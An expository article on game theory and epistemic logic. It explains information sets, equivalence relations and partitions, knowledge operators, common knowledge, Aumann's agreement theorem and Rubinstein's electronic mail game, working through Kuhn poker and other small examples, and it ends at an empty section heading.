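# Modelling Knowledge in Games of Imperfect Information with Equivalence Relations

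## Game trees, unseen moves and information sets

In a game of imperfect information, some player must at some point act without having seen everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, since players cannot see each other's cards, and sealed-bid auctions and many negotiations are also games of this kind. Chess is not, because both players see the board and every move. Game theorists usually describe what a player can see with an equivalence relation, which groups together the possible courses of play that look the same to that player. The player then knows whatever is true of every course of play in the group that contains the actual one.

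### The tree

A game in extensive form is a tree that starts at one point and branches at every move. Each point of the tree is a *history*, the finite sequence of moves that leads to it from the start. The root is the empty sequence, written ∅. Every history at which play continues belongs to one player, who picks one of the branches leaving it. A history at which play stops is *terminal*, and each player receives a number there, called the payoff.

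Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, describes chance as a fictitious player who picks branches according to fixed, known probabilities. Dice rolls and card deals then become moves like any other, which is convenient because a hidden card and a hidden decision can both be treated as a move that some player did not see.

*Games in Dynamic-Epistemic Logic* (2001), by the logician Johan van Benthem, gives a small example. Player A chooses c or d and seals the choice in an envelope. Player E, who cannot look inside, then chooses a or b. E wins by answering c with a, or d with b; otherwise A wins. We can set the payoffs at 1 for winning and −1 for losing. The game has seven histories.

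| History | What happens there |
|---|---|
| ∅ | A chooses c or d |
| c | E chooses a or b |
| d | E chooses a or b |
| ca | E wins |
| cb | A wins |
| da | A wins |
| db | E wins |

If A instead writes the choice on a postcard that E can read, E can now win every time, even though the histories, moves and winners are the same. The tree alone therefore does not show that E cannot tell c from d in the envelope version.

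### Equivalence relations and partitions

A relation on a set specifies, for each ordered pair of members, whether the first is related to the second. It is an equivalence relation when it is reflexive (everything is related to itself), symmetric (if x is related to y, then y is related to x) and transitive (if x is related to y and y to z, then x is related to z). The relation "looks the same as" plausibly has all three properties.

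Suppose a dealer draws one card from a deck consisting of a jack, a queen and a king, and tells an onlooker only whether it is the king. The onlooker cannot tell the jack from the queen, so the relation holds for five of the nine ordered pairs of cards: (J,J), (Q,Q), (K,K), (J,Q) and (Q,J). Grouping related cards gives {J, Q} and {K}, which form a *partition*, a division of a set into non-overlapping cells that together cover it.

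Equivalence relations and partitions always match up in this way. Given a partition, we can call two members related when they lie in the same cell. Every member shares a cell with itself, and sharing a cell is symmetric. If x shares a cell with y, and y with z, then all three are in the same cell, because y belongs to only one.

Conversely, an equivalence relation gives a partition in which the cell of x contains everything related to x. Reflexivity puts x in its own cell, so the cells cover the set. If the cells of x and y share a member z, then x and y are both related to z. By symmetry and transitivity, x is related to y and anything related to one is related to the other, so the two cells are identical. The two constructions are inverses, so a set has exactly as many equivalence relations as partitions. A set of three cards has five of each, and the partitions are: all the cards together,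 all of them separate, or any one of the three apart from the other two.

That argument depends mainly on transitivity. An onlooker with poor eyesight might confuse the jack with the queen and the queen with the king, but never the jack with the king. This relation is reflexive and symmetric, but the groups of cards the onlooker confuses with the jack, queen and king are {J, Q}, {J, Q, K} and {Q, K} respectively. These groups overlap, so they do not form a partition.

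Game theorists sometimes start instead with a function that assigns to each history h the set P(h) of histories that the player cannot rule out there. Such a function yields a partition exactly when h always belongs to P(h), and P(h′) equals P(h) whenever h′ belongs to P(h). This test comes from a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein and appears in *Belief inducibility and informativeness*, where each player receives a private message and cannot rule out any history that carries the same message. Both conditions hold there because having the same message is an equivalence relation. In the same way, a partition describes a player's ignorance whenever that ignorance comes entirely from getting the same signal in different situations, as it does in many games.

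### Information sets

For a player i, the *indistinguishability relation* ~_i links two histories when i cannot tell them apart. The *cell* [h]_i is the set of all histories that i cannot distinguish from h. An *information set* is a cell made up of histories at which i is about to move. In the envelope game, A has one information set, {∅}, and E has one, {c, d}. In the postcard version, E has two, {c} and {d}. A game has perfect information when every information set has a single member, as in the postcard version or in chess.

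The notation is the same whatever the reason for the uncertainty. Van Benthem mentions players with limited memory, players who perceive others' moves badly, and games whose rules impose ignorance, as card games do. A tree can show only one move at a time, so it represents simultaneous choices by having one player move without seeing the other's move. Here E moves after A but sees nothing of A's move, so the two could equally be moving simultaneously.

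The same actions must be available at every history in an information set. Farina derives this requirement from the assumption that players always know which actions they have. If E could play a or b after c, but only b after d, E could tell from the available moves what the envelope contained, so c and d could not be in the same information set. The requirement also determines what an action is. Van Damme (2018), in *Extensive Form Games*, describes a choice at an information set as consisting of one branch from each history in it. E's choice "a" is therefore a pair of branches, one from c to ca and one from d to da. E picks the pair, and A's earlier move determines which branch play follows.

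Information sets cover only a player's own turns. The standard definition of a game therefore assigns A no cell at the histories c and d, where E moves, although A knows which of the two has occurred. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Synchronic information, knowledge and common knowledge in extensive games*, observe that some meaningful statements about a game have no truth value until someone supplies the missing cells.

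### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn devised in 1950, hides a move by chance, whereas the envelope game hides a player's decision. Kuhn poker is complex enough to allow bluffing. The deck has three cards, ranked J, Q, K from low to high. Each player puts an ante of 1 into the pot, and the dealer gives each of them one card privately; the third card stays out of play. Player 1 may then check (stake nothing more) or bet 1. After a check, player 2 may check or bet 1. A player who faces a bet may fold, giving up the ante, or call, matching the bet. If nobody folds, the players show their cards and the higher card wins.

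Chance moves first, choosing one of six equally likely deals: JQ, JK, QJ, QK, KJ and KQ, with player 1's card written first. After each deal, the betting can reach the same nine positions.

| Moves after the deal | What happens there | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | Player 1 checks or bets | |
| check | Player 2 checks or bets | |
| bet | Player 2 folds or calls | |
| check, bet | Player 1 folds or calls | |
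| check, check | Showdown | +1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| check, bet, fold | Player 1 has folded | −1 |
| check, bet, call | Showdown | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| bet, fold | Player 2 has folded | +1 |
| bet, call | Showdown | +2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's. The game has 55 histories, consisting of the root and nine positions for each of the six deals, and 30 of them are terminal. Chance moves at the root, and each player moves at twelve of the remaining 24. Those 24 histories fall into twelve information sets of two each.

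| Whose turn, and when | Holding J | Holding Q | Holding K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening | {JQ, JK} | {QJ, QK} | {KJ, KQ} |
| Player 1, after check, bet | {JQ, JK} + check, bet | {QJ, QK} + check, bet | {KJ, KQ} + check, bet |
| Player 2, after check | {QJ, KJ} + check | {JQ, KQ} + check | {JK, QK} + check |
| Player 2, after bet | {QJ, KJ} + bet | {JQ, KQ} + bet | {JK, QK} + bet |

An entry such as {QJ, QK} + check, bet stands for the two histories that begin with one of those deals and continue with a check and a bet. Player 1 then holds the queen and faces a bet. Calling wins 2 if the deal was QJ and loses 2 if it was QK, and player 1 has seen nothing that distinguishes the two deals. When player 1 holds the jack or the king, the opponent's card is also hidden, but it does not affect the showdown, because the jack loses to either remaining card and the king beats either.

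Farina varies the rules in three ways, keeping the tree and payoffs the same, to show how much depends on the partition. If the dealer also tells player 1 what player 2 holds, each of player 1's six information sets splits into two sets of one history. If player 2 may not look at her own card, her six sets merge into two, one after a check and one after a bet, and each contains all six deals. In the third variation, player 1 may look at his card only if he checks. His opening move then has a single information set of six histories, while the three sets at which he answers a bet are unchanged.

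### The definitions of 1944 and 1953

The 1944 definition comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* and incorporates a framework that von Neumann had devised in 1928. Hammond (1996), in *How Restrictive Are Information Partitions*, credits them with the standard model, in which a player's possible information at any time is a partition of the set of states. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used sets rather than pictures, starting with the set of all complete plays of the game. For each numbered stage, they defined one partition of this set to record what had happened so far and others to record what the player about to move had learned.

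Because the 1944 definition of a game numbers the stages, the player about to move always knows how many moves have already been made. Battigalli and Bonanno state this as the condition on trees that any two histories in the same information set must have the same number of moves before them.

Textbooks now use the game tree from Kuhn's 1953 paper, *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information*. Kuhn divided the tree's decision points among the players and chance, then divided each player's points into information sets. He kept the requirement that points in the same information set have matching actions, and added that no play may pass through the same information set twice. He did not require points in the same set to have equal numbers of earlier moves. As Hammond recounts in another paper, Kuhn had noticed that von Neumann's framework tacitly assumed that all players know, at every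 stage, the order of their information sets.

Sometimes the gap between the two definitions is trivial. If one history in an information set is a move shorter than the other, a dummy move with only one option can lengthen the shorter path, and Battigalli and Bonanno repair one game this way. This doesn't work for a game in which a coin decides which of two players gets an offer first. If that player refuses, the offer passes to the other, and neither ever learns who came first. Each player has an information set with two histories, one where they are first and one where they are second. To meet the 1944 condition, dummy moves would have to bring each player's two histories to a common depth. But after heads player 1's history comes before player 2's, and after tails it comes later, so player 1's depth would have to be both smaller and greater than player 2's. Kuhn's definition allows this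 game.

### Imperfect and incomplete information

In both running examples the players know the tree, the chances of each deal and everybody's payoffs, and are ignorant only of some move already made. Players can also be ignorant of the game itself. A bidder in an auction, for example, may not know what a painting is worth to the rival bidders, and so may not know their payoffs. Tamer Başar, interviewed in *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, calls information complete when all players share the description of the game, including the objective functions and any probabilities, and incomplete otherwise. Kuhn poker thus has complete but imperfect information.

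Some writers mix up imperfect and incomplete information. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Games*, a 2025 review, uses "incomplete information" for games with several histories in an information set, which is the usual definition of imperfect information.

The two kinds of ignorance are nonetheless closely related through the notion of a *type*. The glossary of *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a type as a full description of a player's attributes, including the player's beliefs about the game and about the other players' beliefs. In the simplest cases it is just a payoff function. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) gives the example of players who know their own payoffs but not exactly one another's, and classes it as a Bayesian game. In papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information by placing a chance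 move at the root of the game tree. This move draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all of them know, and each player then learns only their own type. Not knowing a rival's payoffs then amounts to not having seen an earlier move by chance, and an information set represents it just as it represents not knowing the opponent's card in Kuhn poker.

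## Knowledge as what holds in every state a player cannot rule out

The partition that records what a player cannot tell apart also determines what the player knows. In Kuhn poker, player 1 with the king cannot tell the deal KJ from the deal KQ. He has the higher card in both deals, so he knows that he has the higher card. He does not know that player 2 holds the jack, because that is true only in KJ.

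### The knowledge operator

Logicians call the possibilities in such a model *states* or possible worlds. Here the states are histories. An *event* is a set of states, and it holds at the states in it. For example, "Player 2 holds the jack" is the event {QJ, KJ}. Intersection, union and complement correspond to "and", "or" and "not".

The *knowledge operator* K_i turns an event E into another event, "player i knows E":

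K_i E = {h : [h]_i ⊆ E}

From here on, E alone denotes an event, not the second player in the envelope game. Player i knows E at h when E holds at every history in the cell of h. This condition is the same for all histories in a cell, so K_i E, the set of histories at which i knows E, is the union of the cells that lie inside E.

In the envelope game, the second player's cell is {c, d}. The event "A chose c" contains only c, so she does not know it at either history. In the postcard version, {c} is its own cell, so she knows the event whenever it is true. A player considers an event possible when they do not know it is false, meaning their cell contains at least one state where it holds.

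According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka was the first to set out this approach explicitly, in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He took a claim about what someone knows to divide the possible worlds into those compatible with that knowledge and those incompatible with it. This two-way division is made separately at each state, unlike the partition into cells, which covers all the states at once. The economist Robert Aumann brought models of knowledge with states and an operator into game theory. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he studied what follows when two people both know something, know that the other knows it, and so on.

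### What a player knows after the deal

In Kuhn poker, the states are the six possible deals. Player 1's cells are {JQ, JK}, {QJ, QK} and {KJ, KQ}. He knows an event in exactly those states whose cells lie entirely inside it.

| Event | Deals where it holds | Deals where player 1 knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds the king | KJ, KQ | KJ, KQ |
| Player 2 holds the jack | QJ, KJ | none |
| Player 2 does not hold the jack | JQ, JK, QK, KQ | JQ, JK |
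| Player 2 holds the jack or the king | QJ, KJ, JK, QK | QJ, QK |
| Player 1 has the higher card | QJ, KJ, KQ | KJ, KQ |
| Player 2 has the higher card | JQ, JK, QK | JQ, JK |
| The players hold different cards | all six | all six |

Whatever card he holds, player 1 knows which two cards player 2 might have, but not which one she has. He also knows who would win a showdown if he holds the king or the jack, but not if he holds the queen, even at QJ, where his card is higher.

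When player 1 holds the queen, he knows that player 2 has the jack or the king, but he does not know which. Knowing that one of two events holds is therefore weaker than knowing which one holds. However, a player knows that two events both hold exactly when the player knows that each one holds.

The six deals form 64 events, including the empty one. Each event combines one subset from each of the three two-member cells. Three of a cell's four subsets are incomplete, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 events contain no complete cell, and Player 1 does not know any of these at any deal. The 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 unions of cells are the only events he knows at every deal where they hold. The empty event belongs to both groups, which leaves 30 events that he knows at some of the deals where they hold but not at others.

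If the dealer showed player 1 both cards, each of his cells would contain one deal, and he would know each of the 64 events wherever it holds. If player 2 could not look at her own card, her only cell would contain all six deals, and she would know only what holds at all of them. In general, refining a player's partition can enlarge but never shrink the set of states at which they know a fixed event E, because a cell inside E stays inside E when it is divided.

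### Truth and introspection

Some properties of the knowledge operator K_i hold whatever relation defines it. Let R be any relation between states, write R(h) for the set of states to which h is related, and let the player know E at h when R(h) lies inside E. R(h) lies inside both E and F exactly when it lies inside their intersection, so K_i(E ∩ F) = K_i E ∩ K_i F. If E lies inside F, then K_i E lies inside K_i F, because any R(h) inside E is also inside F. At every state, the player knows the event that contains all states.

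Three further properties do depend on the relation. Write ¬E for the complement of E.

| Property | Statement | In words | What secures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | K_i E ⊆ E | What a player knows is true | R is reflexive |
| Positive introspection | K_i E ⊆ K_i K_i E | A player who knows something knows that they know it | R is transitive |
| Negative introspection | ¬K_i E ⊆ K_i ¬K_i E | A player who does not know something knows that they do not | R is symmetric and transitive |

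Everything a player knows is true exactly when R is reflexive. Suppose the player knows E at h, so R(h) is contained in E. If R is reflexive, h is in R(h) and therefore in E. Conversely, the player knows the event R(h) at h by definition, so if everything known is true, h must belong to R(h), which makes R reflexive.

Many philosophers treat truth as the main difference between knowledge and belief. If player 1 misread his jack as a queen when the deal was JQ, he would consider only QJ and QK possible. Because those possibilities leave out the actual deal, he could be certain of something false.

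Positive introspection, the property that a player who knows E also knows that they know it, is equivalent to transitivity. Suppose R is transitive and the player knows E at h, so R(h) lies inside E. If g is in R(h), transitivity puts every member of R(g) in R(h), and hence in E, so the player knows E at g. This holds for every g in R(h), so at h the player knows that they know E. Conversely, suppose positive introspection holds. The player knows the event R(h) at h, so they also know it at every g in R(h). Each such R(g) therefore lies inside R(h), which is transitivity.

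An onlooker who can tell the jack from the king, but cannot tell the queen from either, can know something without knowing that she knows it. When the card is the jack, she knows that it is not the king. But she cannot rule out the queen, and if the card were the queen, she would not know that it was not the king.

**Negative introspection.** Suppose the player does not know E at h, so some k in R(h) lies outside E. Any g in R(h) is related to h by symmetry, and h is related to k, so g is related to k by transitivity. The player therefore does not know E at any g in R(h), which means that at h they know that they do not know E. In Kuhn poker, player 1 with the queen cannot rule out QJ or QK. They do not know who has the higher card at either deal, so they know that they do not know.

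The proof uses symmetry and transitivity only to show that two states related to h are related to each other. A relation with this property is called Euclidean, and negative introspection holds for every event exactly when the relation is Euclidean. A relation that is both reflexive and Euclidean must be an equivalence relation. If h is related to g, then g is related to h, because h is also related to itself. This gives symmetry. If h is related to g and g to k, then by symmetry g is related to both h and k, so h is related to k. Truth and negative introspection for all events therefore imply that the relation is an equivalence relation, which in turn implies positive introspection.

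Logicians usually work with sentences instead of events. They add a symbol K_i to propositional logic and count "K_i p" as true at a state when p is true at every related state. The sentences that are true at every state of every model built on equivalence relations make up a logic called *S5*. Its axioms are that players know the consequences of what they know, that what they know is true, and that they have negative introspection. Writers often list positive introspection as well, though it follows from the rest. These axioms, with the usual rules of inference, are enough to prove every sentence of S5. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology I* (1999) compares the partition and sentence approaches and finds them in a sense equivalent.

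Hammond explains that each operator with the properties above comes from exactly one partition, in which the cell of h is the intersection of all the events that the player knows at h. At JQ, player 1 knows the 16 events that contain both JQ and JK. The intersection of these events is {JQ, JK}, which is his cell.

Hintikka accepted only part of S5. He endorsed positive introspection because he thought people who claim to know something commit themselves to holding on to it whatever they learn later. But he rejected symmetry, and with it negative introspection. Suppose a person knows more in state t than in state s. According to Hintikka, t is compatible with everything the person knows in s, but s is not compatible with everything they know in t, so the relation holds from s to t but not from t to s.

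The disagreement is about when two states count as related. Suppose player 1 holds the queen and has not glimpsed player 2's card. In a second state, he has glimpsed it and seen the jack. On Hintikka's account he cannot rule out the second state, because nothing he knows contradicts it. If two states are related only when he has the same information in both, he can rule it out, because he would have noticed the glimpse. S5 therefore suits people who can always tell when they have not learned something. Card players usually can, but this is a strong assumption about people in general. The game theorist Dov Samet studies agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance, and their information does not form a partition.

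### Signals

Players learn much of what they know in a game from signals, such as a card, an announcement, or the sight of an opponent's move. Suppose each history h determines what player i has seen and heard, written s_i(h). Then player i cannot tell h from another history g exactly when s_i(h) = s_i(g). Equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so "same signal" is always an equivalence relation. This is the main reason for using equivalence relations in games. In Kuhn poker, the signal is the player's own card together with the betting so far. In the envelope game, the second player gets the same signal after c as after d, while with the postcard her signal is the letter itself.

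Berwanger and Doyen (2020) point out in *Observation and Distinction Representing Information in Infinite Games* that, conversely, any equivalence relation comes from the function that sends each element to its cell. Two histories get the same value exactly when they share a cell, so the function generates the original relation. For the onlooker who learns only whether the card is the king, we can imagine the dealer saying "jack or queen" or "king". "No" and "yes" would work equally well, since all that matters is which cards share a signal. Whether a finite-state machine could produce the signals is a separate question, which becomes important in infinite games.

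So a player's uncertainty is an equivalence relation whenever it comes from a signal in this way. It may not be one if, for example, the history does not determine the signal. In bad light, a player might recognise a jack on one occasion but be unable to tell whether the same card is a jack or a queen on another. The modeller can often fix this by adding a chance move that decides how the card looks. Each state then consists of a card and an impression, and states with the same impression form a cell.

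The other possibility is that the signal is fixed but the player does not draw every conclusion from it. A rule can assign to each state the set of states the player cannot rule out there. Hammond credits the economist John Geanakoplos with observing that grouping together the states that have the same set always gives a partition, even if the sets themselves overlap. The onlooker with poor eyesight has a different set for each of the three cards, so each set can serve as a signal of which card it is. If she noticed that she could not rule out any card, she could conclude that the card was the queen, because with either of the others she could have ruled one out. Her overlapping sets can persist only if she does not understand her own eyesight well enough to reason like this, or if her eyesight varies.

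QJ and QK are "indistinguishable" to Player 1 in the sense that he lacks the information to work out which is the actual deal, as the textbook chapter *A Model for Knowledge* explains. He still knows how the two deals differ.

### Logical omniscience

Whatever relation we choose, the operator makes a player know everything that holds at all states and every logical consequence of what they know. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. It is harmless in Kuhn poker, where the hardest inference about the deal is from one card to the two that remain, but it is a problem in chess. Every cell there contains a single history, so each player knows every truth about the position, including whether White can force a win from the start. The rules determine the answer, so the players "know" it before the first move, although no human could work it out at the board.

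The muddy children puzzle gives a short example of the inference. In the two-child version, each child can see the other's forehead but not their own. Write M for muddy and C for clean, with child 1 first, so the four states are MM, MC, CM and CC. Child 1's cells are {MM, CM} and {MC, CC}, and child 2's are {MM, MC} and {CM, CC}. Suppose both are muddy. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which eliminates CC, and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy.

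At CM, child 2 would see a clean face, realise that their own must be muddy, and answer yes. At MC, child 1 would do the same. But at MM neither can tell, so both answer no, and these answers eliminate CM and MC. Child 1's cell is now {MM}, so under the operator he knows that he is muddy. But if child 1 reasons slowly, he may still say that he does not know when the father asks again.

*A Model for Knowledge* contains both this objection and the usual defence, which is to read "player i knows E" as "E follows from player i's information". On this reading, the slow child has the information but has failed to use it. The reading suits game theory well because the rules determine what information each player receives, and a player can base a choice only on that information, however clever they are. The operator then gives the most that any player in that position could work out, and a real player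 may work out less.

Hintikka first responded along similar lines. He accepted that someone can know p and fail to see that q follows, and proposed calling a denial of q "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Critics, including the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, objected that the word describes a defect in a set of propositions, when the limitation is in the person's ability to reason. Hintikka's later solution allows people to count as possible some worlds that contain contradictions they have not noticed. Hintikka (1989) calls the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken" and acknowledges that it seems a grave objection to his whole approach.

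The defence is convincing for one player's information on its own, but less so once players learn from each other's behaviour. Child 2's "no" eliminates CM only if child 2 would have worked out the answer at CM. If child 2 might be slow, the "no" is compatible with CM, and child 1's cell is still {MM, CM}. So child 1's information depends on how well child 2 reasons and on what child 1 can assume about that. The standard solution assumes that all the children reason perfectly and that they can all rely on this. A poker player who draws conclusions from an opponent's bet needs a similar assumption.

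### States left out, and states treated alike

The model also assumes that the list of states is complete. Suppose player 2 may have peeked at player 1's card. Each of the six deals can then occur with or without a peek, so the model needs twelve states. Player 1 has three cells of four states each, because his own card leaves open both player 2's card and whether she has peeked. Player 2 has three cells of two states where she has not peeked and six cells of one state where she has.

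In the six-deal model, no state includes a peek, so player 1 is in effect certain that none has occurred. Leaving a possibility out of the states thus gives the players knowledge they may not have. *A Model for Knowledge* likewise says that if there is any doubt about whether a child can see, the description of the states has to include it.

Enlarging the list of states often restores a partition that seemed to fail. The more interesting claim is that the player's information forms a partition on *some* set of states, and Hammond stresses that the standard model was never meant to work on an arbitrary one. But neither version of the poker model describes a player 1 to whom it has never occurred that player 2 might peek. With six states he is sure that she has not peeked, and with twelve he is unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic logic notes that the standard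 framework fixes all the relevant propositions at the outset, so it has no place for a proposition that someone has yet to think of.

What a player knows depends only on which states are in her cell, not on how probable they are. Player 1 with the queen does not know that player 2 has the jack, even if the dealer has stacked the deck so that player 2 has it 99 times in 100. In the models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes, a player can even assign probability 1 to an event without knowing it, because her cell can contain a state of probability zero where the event is false.

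## Knowledge about other players' knowledge

Since K_i E is itself an event, we can apply a knowledge operator to it, for the same player or a different one. K_1 K_2 E is the event "player 1 knows that player 2 knows E", and K_1 ¬K_2 E is "player 1 knows that player 2 does not know E". To compute either, we need both players' partitions of the same set of states.

In Kuhn poker, each of player 1's cells contains the two deals in which he holds a given card, and player 2's cells are {QJ, KJ}, {JQ, KQ} and {JK, QK}. Player 2 knows who has the higher card when she holds the jack or the king, which covers the deals QJ, KJ, JK and QK. Only one of player 1's cells, {QJ, QK}, lies inside that event. So player 1 knows that player 2 knows who has the higher card only when he holds the queen, and then he does not know who has it himself. With the jack or the king, he cannot tell whether she knows.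 When he holds the king, he also knows that player 2 does not know this, because each of her cells contains a deal in which he holds another card.

### The ring of deals

The two players' cells link all six deals in a ring:

JQ ~_1 JK ~_2 QK ~_1 QJ ~_2 KJ ~_1 KQ ~_2 JQ

If the deal is QK, both players know that it is not KQ, since player 1 does not have the king and player 2 does not have the queen. The event "both players know that the deal is not KQ" contains fewer deals than the event "the deal is not KQ", and each further level of mutual knowledge contains fewer still.

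| Statement | Deals where it holds |
|---|---|
| The deal is not KQ | JQ, JK, QJ, QK, KJ |
| Both players know this | JK, QJ, QK |
| Both know that both know it | QK |
| Both know that both know that both know it | none |

The last line fails because three doubts connect QK to KQ. At QK, player 1 cannot rule out QJ. At QJ, player 2 cannot rule out KJ, and at KJ, player 1 cannot rule out KQ. Any deal can be reached from any other in at most three such steps, so if an event leaves out even one deal, its third level contains no deals.

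### Common knowledge, defined twice

An event is *mutual knowledge* when everyone knows it, and *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late, but may think that nobody else does. If one student announces it to the class, it becomes common knowledge. The sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical treatment in 1967, and the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical one in *Convention* (1969). Lewis later regretted the term because he had analysed something closer to shared belief, which can be false.

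K_N E denotes the event that every player knows E, which is the intersection of the events K_i E. K_N² E denotes K_N K_N E, and so on. On the first definition, E is common knowledge at h when h belongs to every event in the sequence K_N E, K_N² E, K_N³ E, ...

The second definition uses chains like the one in the ring. A state is *reachable* from h in m steps if a chain of m links joins them, where each link connects two states that some player cannot tell apart. E is common knowledge at h when every state reachable from h, in any number of steps, lies in E. Reachability is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it partitions the states. Each cell of this partition is a union of player 1's cells and a union of player 2's. It is the finest such partition, since any partition with this property must keep linked states together. Game theorists call it the finest common coarsening, or the *meet*.

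The two definitions agree because K_N^m E holds at h exactly when E contains every state reachable from h in m steps. For m = 1, this is the definition of the knowledge operators. If it is true for some m, then K_N^(m+1) E holds at h exactly when K_N^m E holds at every state one step from h, which means that E contains every state reachable from h in m + 1 steps. So the whole infinite list holds at h exactly when E contains every reachable state. Aumann used the list to explain the idea in the summary of his 1976 paper, but his formal definition used the common coarsening, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*.

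The second definition is much easier to apply. In Kuhn poker, the common coarsening has a single cell containing all six deals, so the only common knowledge about the deal is what holds at all six, for example that the players hold different cards. In the envelope game, no link leads out of the second player's cell {c, d}, and she doesn't know which answer wins at either history. Her ignorance is therefore common knowledge, as van Benthem notes.

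The ring breaks if the dealer announces whether the king is in play. Player 1 can then tell all the deals apart except KJ and KQ, and player 2 can tell them all apart except JK and QK. The common coarsening is {JQ}, {QJ}, {KJ, KQ} and {JK, QK}. At KQ it is therefore common knowledge that player 1 holds the king, although the dealer didn't say who had it. Player 2 can see that she doesn't have it, and player 1 knows that she can see this.

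### Agreeing to disagree

A *prior* is the probability a person gives to each state before learning anything, and a *posterior* is the probability they give to an event once they know their cell. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

To see why, let M be the cell of the common coarsening that contains the actual state, and suppose it is common knowledge that player 1's posterior for E is r_1 and player 2's is r_2. Then player 1's posterior is r_1 at every state in M. Since M is a union of player 1's cells and E has probability r_1 given each of them, averaging over the cells shows that E has probability r_1 given M. M is also a union of player 2's cells, so by the same argument E has probability r_2 given M. Therefore r_1 = r_2.

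The theorem needs the shared cell because two players can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely states, 1 to 4, and E is {1, 4}. Player 1's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and player 2's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. At state 1, player 1's posterior is 1/2 and player 2's is 1/3. Player 2 knows player 1's posterior because it is 1/2 everywhere, and player 1 knows player 2's because it is 1/3 at both states in his cell. But player 2 cannot rule out state 3, where player 1 could not rule out state 4, and at state 4 player 2 would be certain of E. So player 2 does not know that player 1 knows her posterior, and the theorem does not apply.

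In *Agreeing to agree*, Lehrer and Samet ask when two people can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event E coincide. They prove that this is possible for some common prior exactly when there is a non-empty finite event F with two properties. At F, it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether E occurred, and this remains true when F itself becomes common knowledge.

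The ring of deals has such an event, E = {JQ, QK, KJ}, which contains every second deal around the ring. Each cell of either player's partition contains one deal in E and one outside it, so both players give E probability 1/2 whatever the deal, and this is common knowledge. F can be the set of all six deals.

The common prior is the assumption most open to dispute. If two people keep disagreeing after their opinions have become common knowledge, either they started from different priors or they did not update as the theorem requires, and the theorem does not show which.

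### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a very long but finite chain of "I know that you know" can lead to quite different behaviour from common knowledge. His example is closely related to the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals must agree to attack together but can communicate only by unreliable messenger.

Two players face one of two games, X or Y, and each must choose x or y. Game Y has probability q, which is less than 1/2. Suppose each player gets 2 if both choose the action that matches the game, and 0 if both choose the other action. If they choose differently, the one who chose y loses 3 and the one who chose x gets 1. So y is risky, and worth choosing only if the game is Y and the other player is likely to choose y too.

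Only player 1 learns which game it is. If it is Y, his computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it automatically. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with a small probability ε, and the exchange stops when this happens. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent. A state is a pair of these two numbers.

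| State | Game | Probability | Player 1's cell | Player 2's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | X | 1 − q | {(0,0)} | {(0,0), (1,0)} |
| (1,0) | Y | qε | {(1,0), (1,1)} | {(0,0), (1,0)} |
| (1,1) | Y | qε(1 − ε) | {(1,0), (1,1)} | {(1,1), (2,1)} |
| (2,1) | Y | qε(1 − ε)² | {(2,1), (2,2)} | {(1,1), (2,1)} |
| (2,2) | Y | qε(1 − ε)³ | {(2,1), (2,2)} | {(2,2), (3,2)} |

The table continues this way without end. The cells link the states in a line that starts at (0,0), where the game is X. Every state is reachable from (0,0), so it is never common knowledge that the game is Y. But the number of levels of "everyone knows" that hold grows with the number of messages. If the computers have sent 1,000 messages in all, the state is 1,000 links from (0,0), so 999 levels hold. When ε is one in a thousand, the computers send an average of 1,000 messages in game Y.

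Nevertheless, in every equilibrium both players choose x in every state. We can show this by working along the line.

1. At (0,0), player 1 knows that the game is X, and x pays him more than y whatever player 2 does.
2. Suppose player 2 has sent nothing. She cannot tell (0,0) from (1,0), but (0,0) is the more likely, because 1 − q is more than 1/2 and qε is less. Player 1 chooses x there. If she chooses y, she loses 3 with probability above 1/2 and otherwise gains at most 2, so on average she loses. If she chooses x, she never loses, so she chooses x.
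3. Suppose player 1 has sent t messages, where t is at least 1. He cannot tell whether his last message went astray, which is state (t, t−1), or whether the reply did, which is state (t, t). The first is more likely, because a reply can go astray only if his message arrived. In that state player 2 has sent t − 1 messages, and we have already shown that she then chooses x. The calculation in step 2 applies again, so player 1 chooses x.
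4. Suppose player 2 has sent t messages. Either her last one went astray or the next one from player 1 did. The first is more likely, and in that case player 1 has sent t messages and chooses x. So she chooses x too.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on covers every state. When the game is Y, both players get 0. If Y were common knowledge, both choosing y would be an equilibrium in which each gets 2.

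Most people would surely choose y after a few hundred confirmations, and this need not be a mistake. The induction requires each player to be certain that the other is following it, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on back to the start. A player who thinks the other will probably treat the long exchange as enough reason to choose y does better by choosing y too.

### When nearby models give nearby payoffs

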